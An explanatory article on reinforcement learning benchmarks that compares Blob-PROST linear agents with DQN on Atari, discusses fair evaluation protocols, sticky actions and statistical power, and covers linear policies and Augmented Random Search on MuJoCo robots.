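B-PROS describes only the current screen, whereas DQN takes four screens as input and can detect movement from them. Liang and colleagues therefore added features that compare the current screen with the one five frames (a twelfth of a second) earlier. *The Success of DQN in Shallow RL* (Machado, 2016) gives the example of a yellow pixel that was two blocks above where a green pixel is now.

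The added features can also pair a colour with itself. For example, if white was in one tile and is now in the next tile to the right, the ball has probably moved right. Swapping the colours also swaps past and present, so no two of these features are duplicates, and there are about 13.7 million of them. The combined set, B-PROST (the T stands for time), has 20,598,848 features.

The tiles are 10 pixels wide, so the features can miss small movements. A ball that moves one pixel per frame covers 5 pixels between the two screens and crosses into a new tile only about half the time.

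For this test, Liang and colleagues switched to conditions closer to DeepMind's. Each of the 24 trials lasted 200 million frames, with a random delay at the start of each episode and only those joystick actions that have distinct effects in the game. Under the new protocol, B-PROS's average score in Pong rose from 4.9 to 10.9 with the same features, while B-PROST averaged 18.9. In Enduro, B-PROS fell from 240 to 35, apparently because of the random delays, while B-PROST scored 208. B-PROST had the higher average in 40 of 49 games. Of the three steps, this one best isolates the effect of the added features, because they were the only difference between the two agents.

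### Blobs instead of pixels

DQN's small filters are well suited to detecting patterns the size of typical Atari objects. B-PROST does not represent objects, so an enemy drawn across four tiles produces four sets of offsets to the player's ship. To address this, Liang and colleagues grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs. Objects often have small gaps between their parts, so the program also joins pixels of the same colour that lie in the same 6 by 6 square. It then represents each blob by the centre of the smallest rectangle around it.

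The rest of the construction is the same as before, but the tiles are smaller, at 4 by 7 pixels. The resulting set, Blob-PROST, contains:

- 153,600 features for single blobs, from 40 × 30 tiles and 128 colours
- 38,182,976 for pairs of blobs on the current screen
- 76,365,824 for pairs across the two screens

The total is 114,702,400 features, more than 60 times the number of weights in DQN, but only a tiny fraction are active at once. A Pong screen has about 6 blobs, which can activate at most 63 features. The busiest game, Battle Zone, had up to 412 blobs on a screen. The agent needs to store weights only for features it has encountered. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which used Blob-PROST to guide exploration, notes that this is a relatively small number in any one game.

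The averages for the nine tuning games show the effect of each step. The first two columns come from the shorter test, and the next three from the longer one:

| Game | Basic, 5,000 episodes | B-PROS, 5,000 episodes | B-PROS, 200 million frames | B-PROST, 200 million frames | Blob-PROST, 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 862 | 4,079 | 8,194 | 8,929 | 4,401 |
| Beam Rider | 929 | 1,529 | 1,687 | 1,809 | 1,902 |
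| Breakout | 3.3 | 13.5 | 7.1 | 15.0 | 46.7 |
| Enduro | 112 | 240 | 35 | 208 | 257 |
| Freeway | 11.3 | 31.0 | 23.8 | 29.1 | 31.5 |
| Pong | −19.2 | 4.9 | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| Q*bert | 614 | 1,100 | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 |
| Seaquest | 579 | 1,048 | 1,366 | 1,636 | 1,664 |
| Space Invaders | 204 | 385 | 505 | 583 | 723 |

Blobs helped most in Breakout and in Q*bert, where the agent regularly completed the first level. In Asterix they halved the score, perhaps because the program merged separate objects into one. Over 49 games, Blob-PROST was significantly better than B-PROST in 23 and significantly worse in 14. Some of the improvement may come from the smaller tiles, which also make the movement features more precise. For example, the ball that moves 5 pixels between screens now always enters a new tile. Liang and colleagues did not test blobs with the old tile size, so we can't separate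 the two effects.

### The comparison with DQN's published scores

DeepMind published one DQN training run per game, testing the agent every 4 million frames and reporting the score of the best version. Liang and colleagues reported the score of the final version from each of their 24 trials, which is stricter because a late collapse lowers the reported score. In Up 'n Down, many Blob-PROST runs improved steadily and then suddenly lost most of their score. DeepMind also ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, and Liang and colleagues chose not to use information about lost lives.

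The researchers had only one DQN run per game to compare against, so they ranked Blob-PROST's trials by score and compared them with that run. Blob-PROST's middle trial beat DQN's run in 21 of 49 games, and its best trial did so in 32. If DQN had been compared with itself in this way, its middle trial would have won in about half the games. Averaged over the games, 41% of Blob-PROST's trials scored higher than DQN's run.

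Here is a selection of the results:

| Game | Blob-PROST, middle trial | Blob-PROST, best trial | DQN | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.2 | 20.5 | 18.9 | 9.3 |
| Frostbite | 3,558 | 4,534 | 328 | 4,335 |
| Krull | 7,464 | 33,263 | 3,805 | 2,395 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 400 | 2,508 | 0 | 4,367 |
| Space Invaders | 713 | 890 | 1,976 | 1,652 |
| Breakout | 33 | 190 | 401 | 32 |
| Atlantis | 19,983 | 42,938 | 85,641 | 29,028 |
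| Star Gunner | 1,180 | 1,652 | 57,997 | 10,250 |

The middle trial gives the fairer comparison, because the best of 24 trials has an advantage over a single trial, even one from which DeepMind chose the best version. Two equally good agents would split 49 games at least as unevenly as 21 to 28 about 39% of the time, so the count alone doesn't show that DQN was better.

But counting wins ignores their size. DeepMind's main claim was that DQN reached at least 75% of a human player's score in 29 games. Blob-PROST's middle trial did so in 20 and its best trial in 34, so a typical run was clearly behind DQN by this measure. The Tennis win, one of the 21, also means very little, because Blob-PROST scored 0 to DQN's −2.5 and an agent can score 0 by never serving.

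Liang and colleagues judged Blob-PROST competitive with DQN but "likely slightly worse overall". They also tested it with all 18 actions, rather than only the ones each game used, and were surprised that it did slightly better against DQN. The redundant actions may have helped it explore. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reran both agents under the same protocol.

### Computing costs

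On the same 3.2 GHz processor, Blob-PROST made between 56 and 300 decisions a second, depending on the game, and DQN made about 5. At those speeds, one run of 200 million frames takes Blob-PROST from 1.5 to just over 8 days, and DQN almost four months. Blob-PROST usually needed less memory as well. It used 50 megabytes in Pong, 9 gigabytes in Battle Zone, and no more than 3.7 gigabytes in any other game, while DQN used about 9.8 gigabytes in every game.

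A graphics processor raised DQN's speed to about 330 frames a second, so a run took roughly a week. According to Rodrigo Toro Icarte's seminar slides on the paper, this was 83 decisions a second, compared with about 150 for Blob-PROST in most games. Even so, 24 trials of DQN in each of the 49 games would have taken one graphics processor more than 22 years, so Liang and colleagues had to rely on DeepMind's single runs. Clark and colleagues' later agent would need less than half a day per run.

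### How much the features do before the weighted sum

Blob-PROST is linear in its weights but far from linear in the pixels, because finding blobs, multiplying pairs and taking the maximum over all positions are non-linear operations. One could describe the agent as a network whose designers built every layer except the last by hand. Its success therefore doesn't show that a weighted sum of raw pixels is enough for these games, and DeepMind's test of a linear layer on pixels suggests that it isn't.

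The features also contain knowledge about Atari games. Mnih and colleagues made this objection to the earlier linear agents in 2013, saying that they used "significant prior knowledge about the visual problem". Those agents removed the background and treated every colour separately. Many Atari games draw each type of object in its own colour, so separating the colours comes close to giving the agent a map of each type. DQN had to learn to detect objects from grey images. Blob-PROST doesn't need to remove the background, because most backgrounds reduce to a few blobs, but it still relies on colour, and its method for finding objects is fixed before learning begins.

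Liang and colleagues reply that DQN's designers built in knowledge too. The designers chose filters that work the same way across the whole screen, made them about the right size for Atari objects and supplied four screens at a time. Machado argues that these choices explain a large part of DQN's performance. Norton's later results with random filters support this argument, at least for Pong. Neither side adapted its design to individual games, and Blob-PROST uses the same 114.7 million possible features in all of them.

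The reply is partly convincing, but shared filters are a more general kind of knowledge than the link between colour and object type. The filters are useful for almost any image, including photographs, while the link is a peculiarity of old video games. If a game drew the same enemy in four colours, Blob-PROST would have to learn about each colour separately.

Liang and colleagues also designed their features after DQN had succeeded, using its network as a guide. Their work is therefore good evidence about why DQN's features were better than the earlier hand-built ones, but weaker evidence that researchers would have found such features without a deep network to copy. Machado calls fixed features an intermediate step and expects general agents to learn their own features.

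Giving a deep agent objects as well is one way to separate the benefit of the inputs from the benefit of the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports that agents trained with PPO on images showing only the objects did at least as well as those trained on ordinary greyscale screens. Some of Blob-PROST's strength may therefore come from information that would have helped DQN too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), object-based agents coped better when a game's appearance changed, but many still relied on shortcuts that failed when its rules changed.

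### Where pairs are not enough

DQN's largest leads were in games such as Breakout, Atlantis and Star Gunner. Liang and colleagues suggest that DQN does well in shooting games because it can represent velocities and predict where objects will be. They also think that some games require a view of the whole screen, which pairwise features can't provide. These are conjectures, but the form of the features makes them plausible.

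To aim well, an agent has to know where an enemy is and which way it is moving. Blob-PROST has one feature for a red blob above the ship and another for a red blob that has moved left. When several red enemies are on the screen, no feature indicates that the one above the ship is the one moving left, so the agent can only add the weights of the two features.

In Breakout, a player who opens a channel through all six rows of bricks can send the ball behind the wall, where it destroys many bricks without returning to the paddle. Suppose the value is 1 if all six rows have a gap in the same column and 0 otherwise. A linear function of features for single gaps and pairs of gaps cannot represent this value exactly. If the weights are the same for all rows, the estimate has the form a + bn + cn², where n is the number of rows with a gap in that column. Any formula of this form that equals 0 for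 n = 0 to 5 also equals 0 for n = 6, where the value should be 1. Unequal weights don't help, because if they gave an exact formula, averaging them over all orderings of the rows would give an exact formula with equal weights. The difficulty is greater with Blob-PROST, which has no features for gaps and reduces an unbroken row of bricks to its centre point.

Poor training also contributed to the gap in Breakout. With the same features, the best trial averaged 190 points and the median trial 33, so the features can express much better play than Sarsa(λ) usually found. In Star Gunner, by contrast, no trial averaged more than 1,652 points, compared with 664 for random play and 57,997 for DQN. Neither movement features nor blobs made much difference there, with averages of 1,355 for B-PROS, 1,020 for B-PROST and 1,228 for Blob-PROST.

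Adding features for three blobs at a time would cover more of these cases, but the agent would have much more to compute for every decision. A screen with 412 blobs has about 85,000 pairs and 11.6 million triples.

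## Rerunning linear and deep agents under one protocol

Liang and colleagues could compare their linear agent only with DQN's published scores. The two groups had trained and tested their agents differently, so part of any gap in scores could have come from the procedure. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018), Marlos Machado, Marc Bellemare and colleagues reran both agents under the same rules and examined how earlier Atari experiments had differed. Hundreds of papers had used the ALE by then, and researchers often compared their agents with scores obtained under different rules because rerunning an older agent took a lot of resources.

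### Rules that can favour one agent

DeepMind's single run in each game may have been lucky or unlucky. More runs give a more reliable average, but researchers who report only the best run favour whichever agent they have the compute to run most often, usually the linear one. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 24 runs is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 5 about 1.2.

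Scores also rise and fall within a run, and DeepMind's published scores came from the best weights in each run. Suppose an agent's 50 test scores during a run vary around 1,000 points with a standard deviation of 100 and no lasting improvement. The best score will be about 1,225. Testing the chosen weights again removes the luck of the first test, but not the benefit of choosing weights from a point in the run when the agent played well.

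Reporting the best weights therefore favours unstable agents, which are often deep. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares DQN with table-based learners over 50 seeds. Late in training, a typical DQN run's scores varied between tests with a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points, compared with at most 0.6 for the paper's own table-based method.

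But in Centipede, the linear agent was less stable than DQN. In Machado and colleagues' experiments, its average score fell from 15,600 points after 100 million frames to 1,189 after 200 million, while DQN's rose from 2,555 to 2,839. The linear agent therefore scores more than five times as high as DQN when both are judged by their best weights, but less than half as high when both are judged by their final weights.

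Measuring training in episodes favours agents that learn early, because in many games a better player survives longer and so collects more data per episode. Over 5,000 episodes, an agent that always dies after 1,000 frames trains on 5 million frames, while one that always lasts five minutes trains on 90 million. Agents with good fixed features could benefit from this.

Counting frames avoids the problem as long as everyone treats skipped frames the same way. In the Atari experiments of *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), two software settings each repeated every action four times, so an action lasted 16 frames. The agents made fewer than four decisions a second instead of the usual 15. All the paper's Atari runs used these settings, so their scores can be compared with each other but not with most published scores.

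Ending a training episode at each lost life, as DeepMind did, teaches the agent that no further reward follows, which can help it learn to stay alive. An agent that trains on whole games has to learn from its later scores that losing a life is harmful. Many later deep agents used the lost-life signal and Liang and colleagues' linear agent did not, so the signal mostly favoured deep agents. However, Bellemare and colleagues found in 2016 that it can also reduce scores.

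Many researchers let the agent choose only among actions that have an effect in the game, such as moving up or down in Freeway. Any agent should learn faster with fewer useless actions to try. A linear agent might benefit more because it learns separate weights for each action, whereas in DQN all actions share the hidden layers. But Liang and colleagues' agent did slightly better against DQN with all 18 actions, so the effect is hard to predict. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used all 18, but Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, note that most research with sticky actions still uses the reduced sets.

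Choosing settings separately for each game favours agents with many settings, and these agents are usually deep. Machado and colleagues list 15 settings for DQN and 11 for the linear agent, about half of which define its input and features. They recommend choosing settings on a few games and testing on the rest, as Bellemare and colleagues did when they introduced the ALE.

### Sticky actions

The original ALE had no randomness, so the same actions always produced the same game. An agent could score well by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At each frame, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one. A new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late 19% and later than that 6%, with an average delay of a third of a frame.

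Other researchers had added randomness in different ways:

- DeepMind began each test episode with a random number of steps in which the agent did nothing. This has no effect in Freeway, and the rest of the game remains predictable.
- Some experiments started from random points in human games. An agent that starts late in a game of Pong can no longer score 21 points.
- Replacing some actions with random ones can be fatal in Q*bert, where one wrong jump takes the player off the pyramid.
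- Making each action last a random number of frames prevents the agent from reacting until the action ends. With sticky actions, the agent can change its mind at any time.

Machado and colleagues tested the effect of sticky actions in five games, with 50 million frames of training. Scores collapsed for the Brute, an agent that memorises action sequences. DQN's scores changed by 3% or less in four games and fell by 11% in Asterix. The linear agent's scores fell by 18% in Asterix, 12% in Beam Rider, 10% in Seaquest, 19% in Space Invaders and 1% in Freeway.

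Sticky actions lowered the linear agent's scores in Asterix and Space Invaders by more than chance variation between its 24 runs can explain, although the researchers concluded that only the Brute suffered substantially. In Space Invaders, the linear agent led DQN by 723 to 673 without sticky actions but trailed it by 583 to 687 with them.

Sticky actions do not usually change the ranking of deep agents. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for these experiments, found that sticky actions typically lowered scores but left Rainbow ahead of DQN, the agent it improves on. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) still beat the human baseline with sticky actions.

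### The 2018 benchmark

Machado and colleagues ran DQN and Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features on 60 games with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no signal for lost lives. Episodes lasted at most five minutes, and each chosen action lasted five frames. They ran Sarsa(λ) 24 times per game but DQN only five times, because DQN needed a graphics processor. There was no separate test phase, so they scored each agent at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames by averaging its previous 100 training episodes.

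| Game | Linear, 10 million frames | DQN, 10 million | Linear, 200 million | DQN, 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,088 | 1,733 | 4,395 | 2,867 |
| Beam Rider | 1,149 | 694 | 2,232 | 5,701 |
| Freeway | 28.7 | 13.8 | 31.8 | 33.0 |
| Seaquest | 748 | 312 | 1,403 | 1,486 |
| Space Invaders | 458 | 212 | 760 | 824 |

The linear agent led in all five games after 10 million frames, which is about 46 hours of play. After 200 million frames, or about 39 days, DQN led in all but Asterix.

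The other games followed a similar pattern. Machado and colleagues report that DQN was better in under 20% of the games at 10 million frames and that the two agents were comparable at 100 million. In the published averages, DQN led in 12 of the 60 games, exactly 20%, at 10 million frames and in 27 at 50 million. At 200 million it led in 30 of 59 games, because one linear score is missing.

The linear agent's features are ready from the start, whereas DQN has to learn its own, which probably explains much of the linear agent's early lead. But the early scores also reflect a difference in exploration. DQN's random moves fall from 100% of its actions to 1% over the first million frames, while the linear agent makes only 1% random moves from the start.

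In 50 games, the linear agent achieved its highest score at 200 million frames, while DQN did so in only 35. DQN's average score in Breakout, for example, fell from 75 at 50 million frames to 35 at 200 million. The linear agent improved more consistently, but often by very little. In Star Gunner, another 190 million frames raised its average score from 1,002 to 1,108 and DQN's from 603 to 39,270.

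The new rules also changed DQN's scores more than the linear agent's in several games. Here are the averages that Liang and colleagues reported for Blob-PROST and DQN's earlier published scores, next to the 2018 results at 200 million frames:

| Game | Linear, earlier | Linear, 2018 | DQN, earlier | DQN, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 4,401 | 4,395 | 6,012 | 2,867 |
| Breakout | 46.7 | 20.2 | 401 | 35.1 |
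| Pong | 20.1 | 14.5 | 18.9 | 15.1 |
| Q*bert | 6,947 | 6,993 | 10,596 | 9,876 |
| Space Invaders | 723 | 760 | 1,976 | 824 |

Machado and colleagues judged that their rules did not favour either algorithm, but the old rules seem to have inflated DQN's scores in Asterix, Breakout and Space Invaders. The old rules' use of the best weights, signal for lost lives, smaller action set and shorter frame skip may all have contributed, but the researchers changed these together, so we can't separate their effects. The addition of sticky actions was not the main reason for the lower scores in Asterix and Space Invaders, because even without them DQN scored only 3,501 and 673 after 50 million frames.

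### How much five trials can show

DQN's five scores in Asterix averaged 2,867, with a standard deviation of 1,355. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 1,200 to 4,500, which includes the linear agent's 4,395. If the agents were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. In Beam Rider, DQN's lead is about 18 times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance.

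We can estimate how many runs a comparison needs. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the two agents' scores and Δ the true difference between their averages. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each agent needs about

n = (σ₁² + σ₂²)(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ²

runs. Using the 2018 figures, this gives about 7 runs of each agent in Asterix. In Space Invaders, where DQN led by only 64 points and had a standard deviation of 335, it gives about 220.

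Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning for language models. With the variation measured there, establishing a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs per method, and establishing a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

Machado and colleagues also tested whether scores changed between 100 and 200 million frames. They found no significant decline for DQN in any game, but warned that five runs may be too few to detect one. With five runs at each point, such a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about two standard deviations. With 24 runs, it has the same chance of detecting a change of about 0.8 standard deviations. DQN's average score in Atlantis fell by a fifth, from about 291,000 to 232,000, but the drop was not significant. Because both averages came from the same five runs,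 testing the change within each run might have been more sensitive.

Testing many games also risks false positives. In 60 tests at the 5% level, about three will appear significant even if nothing has changed. The linear agent did significantly worse in Carnival, Centipede and Wizard of Wor. The declines in Centipede and Wizard of Wor are far too large to be false positives, but the one in Carnival might be. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this, for instance by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests.

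According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that changing only the random seed in deep reinforcement learning could produce learning curves that did not overlap. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues examined comparisons that used very short Atari training and averaged five runs per game. A change that did nothing looked like an improvement more than half the time. Several well-known improvements disappeared or reversed once the researchers accounted for this uncertainty.

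In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, extra runs quickly narrowed the average 95% interval, from about ±90% of the mean with two runs to ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With three runs, the order of the methods was still unclear. Even so, *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) used three runs per game on 57 sticky-action games, which is understandable given the computation required.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommended the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging, so that a few extreme results can't dominate. We can apply it to the 2018 averages. Suppose 0 stands for random play and 1 for a human player's score, using the reference scores that Fujimoto and colleagues list. They cover 56 of the games:

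| Summary of scores at 200 million frames | Linear | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| Median | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.58 | 0.52 |

DQN has the higher mean, and the linear agent has the higher median and interquartile mean, but none of these differences is large enough to show which agent is better overall. More than half of DQN's lead on the mean comes from Atlantis, where it scored 13.6 on this scale. A reader who wants reliable results across many games would give more weight to the median or interquartile mean, though one interested in an agent's best performance might care more about Atlantis.

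How scores are summarized can also reverse rankings among deep agents. In *OPTS-TTPO*, one version of the new method beat PPO in 27 games and lost in 30 when compared by average score over all of training. When compared by scores at the end of training, it won in 34 and lost in 22. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that confidence intervals can't make two incompatible measures of success comparable.

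### Later deep agents

The near-tie of 2018 did not last. Nagarajan and colleagues trained newer deep agents on 57 games with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no signal for lost lives. One was Double DQN. Another was their own Deep Double Q-learning, which learns two sets of action values and uses each to correct the other. They ran each agent five times for 200 million frames:

| Game | Linear, 2018 | DQN, 2018 | Double DQN, 2025 | Deep Double Q-learning, 2025 |
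|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 4,395 | 2,867 | 13,372 | 22,896 |
| Beam Rider | 2,232 | 5,701 | 3,989 | 5,111 |
| Breakout | 20 | 35 | 163 | 234 |
| Ice Hockey | 12.6 | −3.8 | −6.1 | −4.4 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 574 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 760 | 824 | 3,544 | 5,609 |
| Star Gunner | 1,108 | 39,270 | 53,216 | 59,592 |

Of the 56 games in both studies, Double DQN outscored the 2018 linear agent in 34, and Deep Double Q-learning outscored it in 45. In the newer study, though, an action lasted four frames instead of five, episodes could last 30 minutes instead of five, and the scores came from separate tests with almost no random moves. Longer episodes raise scores in games where a good player can keep going. But much of the improvement is probably real, since longer episodes can hardly explain both a fivefold lead in Asterix and a loss in Ice Hockey.

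The linear agent's early lead has also shrunk. Fujimoto and colleagues compared deep agents after 10 million frames with sticky actions. In Asterix, DQN scored 2,381, Rainbow 2,699, their MR.Q 3,358 and DreamerV3 7,319. At the same point in the 2018 benchmark, the linear agent had scored 2,088 and DQN 1,733, so differences in software and settings can matter as much as the choice between these two agents.

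*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) introduced Wayfarer, a deep agent that learns reusable skills such as climbing down a ladder. The paper tested Wayfarer on ten especially hard games and, as in 2018, scored it during training. Wayfarer had a higher average score than the linear agent in eight of the nine games both had played, including Montezuma's Revenge (4,187 to 574) and Private Eye (34,418 to 44). In Pitfall!, neither agent scored above zero.

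Even this study had to mix protocols. Its scores for DQN and two DQN descendants, Rainbow and IQN, came from runs without sticky actions, with reduced action sets and with information about lives. Lintunen and Machado acknowledge that these differences may favour the older agents. Rainbow and IQN also swapped places when they averaged scores over all of training instead of the last tenth.

None of these later studies reran Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST, so comparisons with it still depend on the 2018 scores. *AtariBench* (2026) tests models that process both images and language on 20 Atari games. It turns sticky actions off, describes each action to the model, and pauses the game while the model selects its next action, so its scores can't be compared directly with those of agents trained under the 2018 rules.

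### What a fair comparison has to match

Even with identical game rules, a comparison between a linear and a deep agent should match five other things:

- inputs: what each agent can observe, including colour and past screens
- data: how many frames each agent trains on
- computation: how much processing each agent needs for training and play
- tuning effort: how many settings the researchers try, and on how many games
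- prior knowledge: what the designers build into the features or the network

Machado and colleagues gave the linear and deep agents the same amount of training data, but the agents' inputs and tuning differed. Only the linear agent received colour input, and the two agents' settings came from separate searches on different games.

Researchers often can't match the two agents on one part of the protocol without making them unequal on another. The linear agent is at least 11 times as fast as DQN on the same processor, so DQN uses far more computation when both train on the same number of frames, and giving both the same computing time lets the linear agent train on far more frames. Tuning creates the same conflict, because trying 20 settings takes much more computing time with DQN.

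Inputs and prior knowledge are even harder to match. If both agents receive raw pixels, the linear one has to work with features that DeepMind's 2015 test showed to be poor. If both receive Blob-PROST's features, the network no longer has to learn to find objects, and its ability to do so is one of the main reasons for using a network. Prior knowledge also has no common unit, so nobody can say whether convolutional filters contain more or less of it than a rule for finding coloured blobs.

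Researchers can match agents in more than one way, for example by reporting results once with equal frames and once with equal computing time, but this multiplies the number of runs. Scott Jordan and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous benchmarking in reinforcement learning often takes too much computation to be practical. If researchers can make only one comparison, the best choice depends on which resource is scarce. Equal data is more useful for a robot that wears out as it practises, while equal computation is more useful for a fast simulator.

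## Searching directly for linear policies

The linear agents in the Atari studies estimated the value of every action and took the best one. A linear policy for one of MuJoCo's simulated robots instead computes the motor torques a directly from the observation s, using a table of weights M:

a = Ms

The table has 102 weights for the half-cheetah (a two-legged runner) and 6,392 for the humanoid.

A policy can be much simpler than the values behind it. Suppose the best torque for a robot leaning at an angle s is always 2s, and the value of a torque falls with the square of its distance from the best one:

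Q(s,a) = −(a − 2s)² = −a² + 4as − 4s²

A linear value function needs the features a², as and s² to express this, while the policy needs only the coefficient 2. A good linear policy may therefore exist even if no weighted sum of the raw observations approximates the values well.

### Gradient training without deep policies

In the mid-2010s most researchers trained these robots with networks of several layers. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, tested whether such networks were necessary. Their linear policy computes Ws + b and adds random noise to each torque so that the agent explores. Training adjusts the weights W, the constants b and the amount of noise.

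They also tried a policy with fixed non-linear features, which they called the RBF policy. Each feature is a sine wave of a random combination of the observations:

y_i = sin(P_i·s/ν + φ_i)

The program draws P_i and φ_i at random and never changes them, and ν sets how quickly the wave varies. The torques are Wy + b plus noise, so the policy is still linear in its learned weights. This policy resembles a two-layer network with a frozen first layer.

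Rajeswaran and colleagues trained both policies with the natural policy gradient. An ordinary policy gradient adjusts the policy's weights to make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. But changing one weight may have little effect, while changing another by the same amount can make the robot fall. The natural gradient therefore measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities of actions. The same step size worked for all the tasks.

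The network scores in the comparison come from public results on OpenAI's website. Those networks were trained with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a closely related method.

| Task | Linear, with noise | Linear, without | RBF, with noise | RBF, without | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 362 | 366 | 361 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,466 | 3,651 | 3,590 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,810 | 4,149 | 6,477 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
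| Walker | 4,881 | 5,234 | 5,631 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 3,980 | 4,607 | 4,297 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 5,873 | 6,440 | 6,237 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

Without noise, the linear policy beat the network only on the swimmer, but scored within 14% of the network on the other five tasks. The RBF policy beat the network on five tasks without noise and on three with noise. It's unclear whether the fair comparison is the one with noise or the one without, because the network scores came from someone else's tests.

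Rajeswaran and colleagues report that simple policies, especially linear ones, trained up to nearly 20 times faster because they had far fewer weights to update. They didn't consistently need less data. To reach a set score on the ant, the linear policy took 39,240 episodes and the network took 73,500, but on the walker the linear policy took 36,840 and the network took 14,250.

### Starting from the ground

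The standard tasks start every episode from nearly the same position, and most end the episode when the robot falls. A walker trained this way walks well until someone pushes it, but then it falls and can't get up because it has never practised from the ground. The swimmer can't return to its original heading if something turns it.

Rajeswaran and colleagues made the tasks harder. Some episodes began with the walker lying down, or with the swimmer or ant facing the wrong way, and no episode ended early. They also adjusted the rewards to suit, and made some robots heavier or weaker. During tests, they pushed the hopper and walker for half a second, which they had never done in training. The best results required both varying the starting positions and removing the early endings.

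On these tasks, the plain linear policy learned to get the walker up and move it forward, but its gait was less efficient. A policy with 500 sine features scored highest, followed by the network. Apparently the plain linear policy was not flexible enough to combine getting up with walking well, and the fixed random features added enough flexibility to do both. The walker's observation is only 17 numbers, so 500 random features can cover it far more thoroughly than they could cover an Atari screen.

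### One step of random search

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht started from the evolution strategies method of *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which trains a network by trying random changes to its weights. That method could use more than a thousand processors at once, and it matched TRPO on MuJoCo with at most ten times as much data. Mania and colleagues replaced the network with a linear policy and removed several parts of the algorithm to simplify training. They called the result Augmented Random Search (ARS).

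In its full version, ARS starts with all weights at zero and repeats these steps:

1. It draws N random directions. Each direction δ is a table of random numbers with the same shape as M.
2. For each direction it runs one episode with the weights M + νδ and one with M − νδ, where ν is a small number, and records the total rewards r₊ and r₋.
3. It ranks the directions by the better of their two rewards and keeps the best b.
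4. It updates the weights: M ← M + α/(bσ) × Σ(r₊ − r₋)δ. The sum runs over the directions it kept, σ is the standard deviation of their 2b rewards, and α is the step size.
5. It updates the mean and standard deviation of each observation, which it uses to normalise the inputs in the next round.

Suppose a policy has two weights, M = (0.5, −0.2), with ν = 0.1 and α = 0.02. ARS tries three directions and keeps two:

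| Direction δ | M + νδ | Reward | M − νδ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | (0.6, −0.25) | 170 | (0.4, −0.15) | 30 |
| (−1, 1) | (0.4, −0.1) | 90 | (0.6, −0.3) | 110 |
| (0.5, 1) | (0.55, −0.1) | 60 | (0.45, −0.3) | 40 |

The update excludes the third direction because the higher of its two rewards, 60, is the lowest among the three directions. The four remaining rewards have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. The weighted sum of directions is 140 × (1, −0.5) − 20 × (−1, 1) = (160, −90). Multiplying by 0.02/(2 × 50) gives a change of (0.032, −0.018), so the new weights are (0.532, −0.218).

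If all the rewards were ten times as large, σ would be too, and the update would stay the same. This scaling matters for the humanoid because, once it can run, a slight change in the weights may make it fall early and lose thousands of points. Without dividing by σ, ARS would take steps a thousand times larger by the 300th round than at the start.

Normalisation gives each observation a similar influence on the search. If one sensor reads between 90 and 100 and another between −1 and 1, the same change in weight alters the policy's output much more when applied to the first sensor. Normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so with a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 98 becomes 1.5. Mania and colleagues could not train a linear policy for the humanoid without this step.

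ARS uses only the total reward of each episode. It doesn't estimate values or bootstrap, so it can't diverge in the way that Q-learning can, although it can get stuck at a poor policy. It also doesn't use information about which moments in an episode went well, which Sarsa and Q-learning use at every step.

### Random search on the MuJoCo robots

Mania and colleagues measured how many episodes each method took to reach a set score, averaged over three runs. The ARS column below gives the best version for each task, and the other two columns use results from Rajeswaran and colleagues:

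| Task | Score to reach | ARS, linear | Natural gradient, linear | TRPO, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 100 | 1,450 | not reached |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker | 4,390 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

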